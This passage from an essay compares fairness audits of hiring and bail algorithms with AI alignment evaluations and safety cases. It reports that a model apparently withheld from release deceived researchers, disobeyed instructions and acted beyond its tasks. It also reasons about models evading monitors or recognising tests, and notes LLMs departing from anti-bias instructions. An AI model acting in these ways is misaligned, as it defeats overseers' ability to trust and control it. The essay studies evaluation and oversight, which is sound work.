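Some fairness researchers do study the cause. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the average. The thesis proposes training a second classifier to predict each person's group from only the SHAP-style scores that explain the model's decisions. If the classifier does better than chance, the thesis concludes that the model treats the groups differently. That conclusion seems too strong, because if men in the sample have more years of experience, experience will add more to men's scores even under a rule that is the same for everyone, and the second classifier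 could detect this.

### From a test result to a decision about release

New York's hiring law has no pass mark, but OpenAI sets one for its own models. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety results. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given.

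All of these are departures from intended behaviour, and none involves a difference between groups. The decision was probably a setback for OpenAI, which had planned the release for October, and people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That ability would also have made the failures more serious, because nobody would have been watching each step.

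On the day of Ray's report, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for deciding when training itself may continue. It proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, a structured argument like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this a goal to build towards and concedes that rigorous arguments will be harder to make for AI models, since each new level of ability brings new complexity.

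A safety case can use a test that would prove little alone. Suppose a dangerous act never occurs in 2,500 trials. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,500, or 1,200 in a million uses. If the developer can also show that a monitor stops 99% of such acts, about 12 would get through, and the safety case can then address how much harm those would do. The 99% figure is the weak point, because a capable model might misbehave mainly where the monitor is least likely to detect it. In that case, the two figures cannot simply be multiplied.

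OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of this kind. The company keeps models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse and misalignment before releasing them to the public.

### Whether the hiring bias was unintended

Comparing a model's behaviour with its developers' intentions is harder when those intentions are unclear. The models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment favoured Black and female applicants without mentioning race or gender in their reasoning. A summary posted on an online forum presented this as a realistic example for alignment researchers, because the bias had appeared despite AI companies' substantial efforts to prevent race and gender bias.

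One commenter doubted that the companies would see it as a failure. The commenter argued that most public pressure on them is about discrimination against women and minorities, so a model that leans slightly the other way gives them a margin of safety, and one that does so silently avoids a controversy. The commenter did not think the companies had planned this, but thought the result suited them well enough to make it a poor example of a model defying its makers.

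Others thought it more likely that developers had expected models trained on human writing to favour White men, and had overcorrected when training them not to. These commenters added that discrimination is illegal in many countries whichever group it favours, and that companies worry more about legal liability than about ideology. Even without any correction, a model trained to write like an educated person may pick up left-leaning attitudes if educated people who write online lean to the left.

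Later evidence fits an accident better than a plan. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training also increased the penalty for disabled candidates, which no company protecting its reputation would want. Gao and colleagues found no clear gap by race or gender in GPT-5.4-mini, so at least one company released a model without the supposed margin of safety. But these studies measured models, so they cannot show what anyone at the companies wanted or was willing to tolerate.

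An auditor does not have to settle that, because the people responsible for a hiring system include the employer who sets it up. Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's experiment contained an instruction against bias. The models departed from it, so their behaviour was not what the person instructing them intended, even if it suited the company that trained them. The commenter's objection is more serious for a model with no such instruction, but the auditor could at least test that model against a published statement of the company's intent, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

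An employer who turns down Todd Baker and interviews Tamika Williams on the same résumé has treated him unfairly whether the cause was a plan, an overcorrection or the politics of the internet, so a fairness auditor hardly needs to distinguish between these causes. The cause does matter for the remedy, because more careful training could fix an overcorrection, but a company that liked the bias would have little reason to try.

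### The objection from outcomes

Some critics think both sides of the COMPAS dispute were arguing about the wrong thing. Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be debatable whether a court may jail people for crimes they might commit, using a score they can't easily challenge. Narayanan cites a survey by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people that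 dangerous. If that is right, jailing people based on these scores would be unjust even if the error rates were equal across racial groups.

Outcomes can differ by race for reasons that have little to do with the tool, as they did in Kentucky. When the state introduced risk scores for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in rural, mostly White counties responded to the scores by becoming much more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

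Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Say a rural county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and a city has 500 of each. Release rates rise by 20 percentage points in the county and 5 in the city, for everyone. The average increases are:

White defendants: (900 × 20 + 500 × 5) / 1,400 = 14.6 points

Black defendants: (100 × 20 + 500 × 5) / 600 = 7.5 points

An audit of the scores alone could not have predicted this.

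Narayanan has a different complaint about hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but to his knowledge none has let independent auditors check whether the products can identify good employees. When journalists tested one tool that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score of an otherwise identical video. Such a tool might treat men and women equally and still be useless. Employers also tend to use these tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the burden falls mostly on poorer applicants, and an audit of a single tool would never detect this pattern.

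He proposes studying the whole organisation that makes the decision instead, including its goals, staff and appeals process. He would still use fairness measures, but only as diagnostics that may alert people to a problem, never as targets. He also credits the fairness movement with some successes. For example, public scrutiny led Amazon to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women, and Facebook to change how it delivers certain advertisements.

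The objection is persuasive for COMPAS, where judges decide how to use the score and the purpose of the system is in dispute. It is less persuasive for the health-care algorithm, where doctors' discretion made little difference and, in tests, a new label removed most of the disparity. The Kentucky case is also a reason to measure tools as well as outcomes, since someone who knew only the statewide figures might have blamed the scores for what the judges did. When an employer lets a language model reject applicants without human review, the model's properties largely determine the outcome.

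### Audits as theatre

A harsher criticism is that audits can make matters worse by lending respectability to unjust systems. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) gives three reasons. Auditors who depend on a client for payment will be tempted to choose a measure that the client's system passes. Any measure leaves out context, such as the history behind the data. And once an audit is complete, the company can cite it in response to any complaint, even if the audit changed nothing.

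The impossibility proofs strongly support the first part of the charge. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool that fails one standard may well pass another, so an auditor who is free to choose the standard after seeing the results can often report a favorable one. The obvious remedy is to fix the standard beforehand, as New York's hiring law does by prescribing the impact ratio. The charge also does not apply to *Gender Shades*, which no client commissioned.

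The post's examples are weaker than its argument. It states that Amazon kept using its biased résumé screener in a different way, whereas Narayanan reports that Amazon scrapped it. It also describes fixing a health-care algorithm by removing race from its inputs, but the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied never used race.

It suggests a warning threshold: if one group's false-positive rate is more than 20% higher than another's, nobody should deploy the system without a written justification. COMPAS would clearly exceed this threshold, since 45% is nearly double 23%. But at Broward County's base rates, any tool with equal PPV and equal FNR across the two groups would have a false-positive rate 63% higher for Black defendants, so every such tool would need a justification. That may be reasonable when the decision is whether to jail someone, but the threshold would not distinguish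 careful developers from careless ones.

Similar criticisms apply to alignment evaluations. A developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what counts as passing. Cotra warns that models may do well on alignment benchmarks because they were trained to, which is a version of the complaint about convenient measures. A good result can also reassure regulators and customers more than it should, particularly if the model recognised the tests.

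Narayanan's objection has a counterpart here. Whether a deceptive model does harm depends on what it has permission to do, who is monitoring it and how quickly they can stop it, and a score on an honesty test measures none of these things. Safety cases partly address this because they have to cover both the model and the safeguards and working practices around it.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that these tests are more than a show, at least at OpenAI, since a company that only wanted to appear safe would have had little reason to give up a flagship product. But this is a single case, and OpenAI judged its own model. Outsiders heard that this model failed, but they have no comparable way to learn how close the released models came to failing, or whether each had to meet the same standard.
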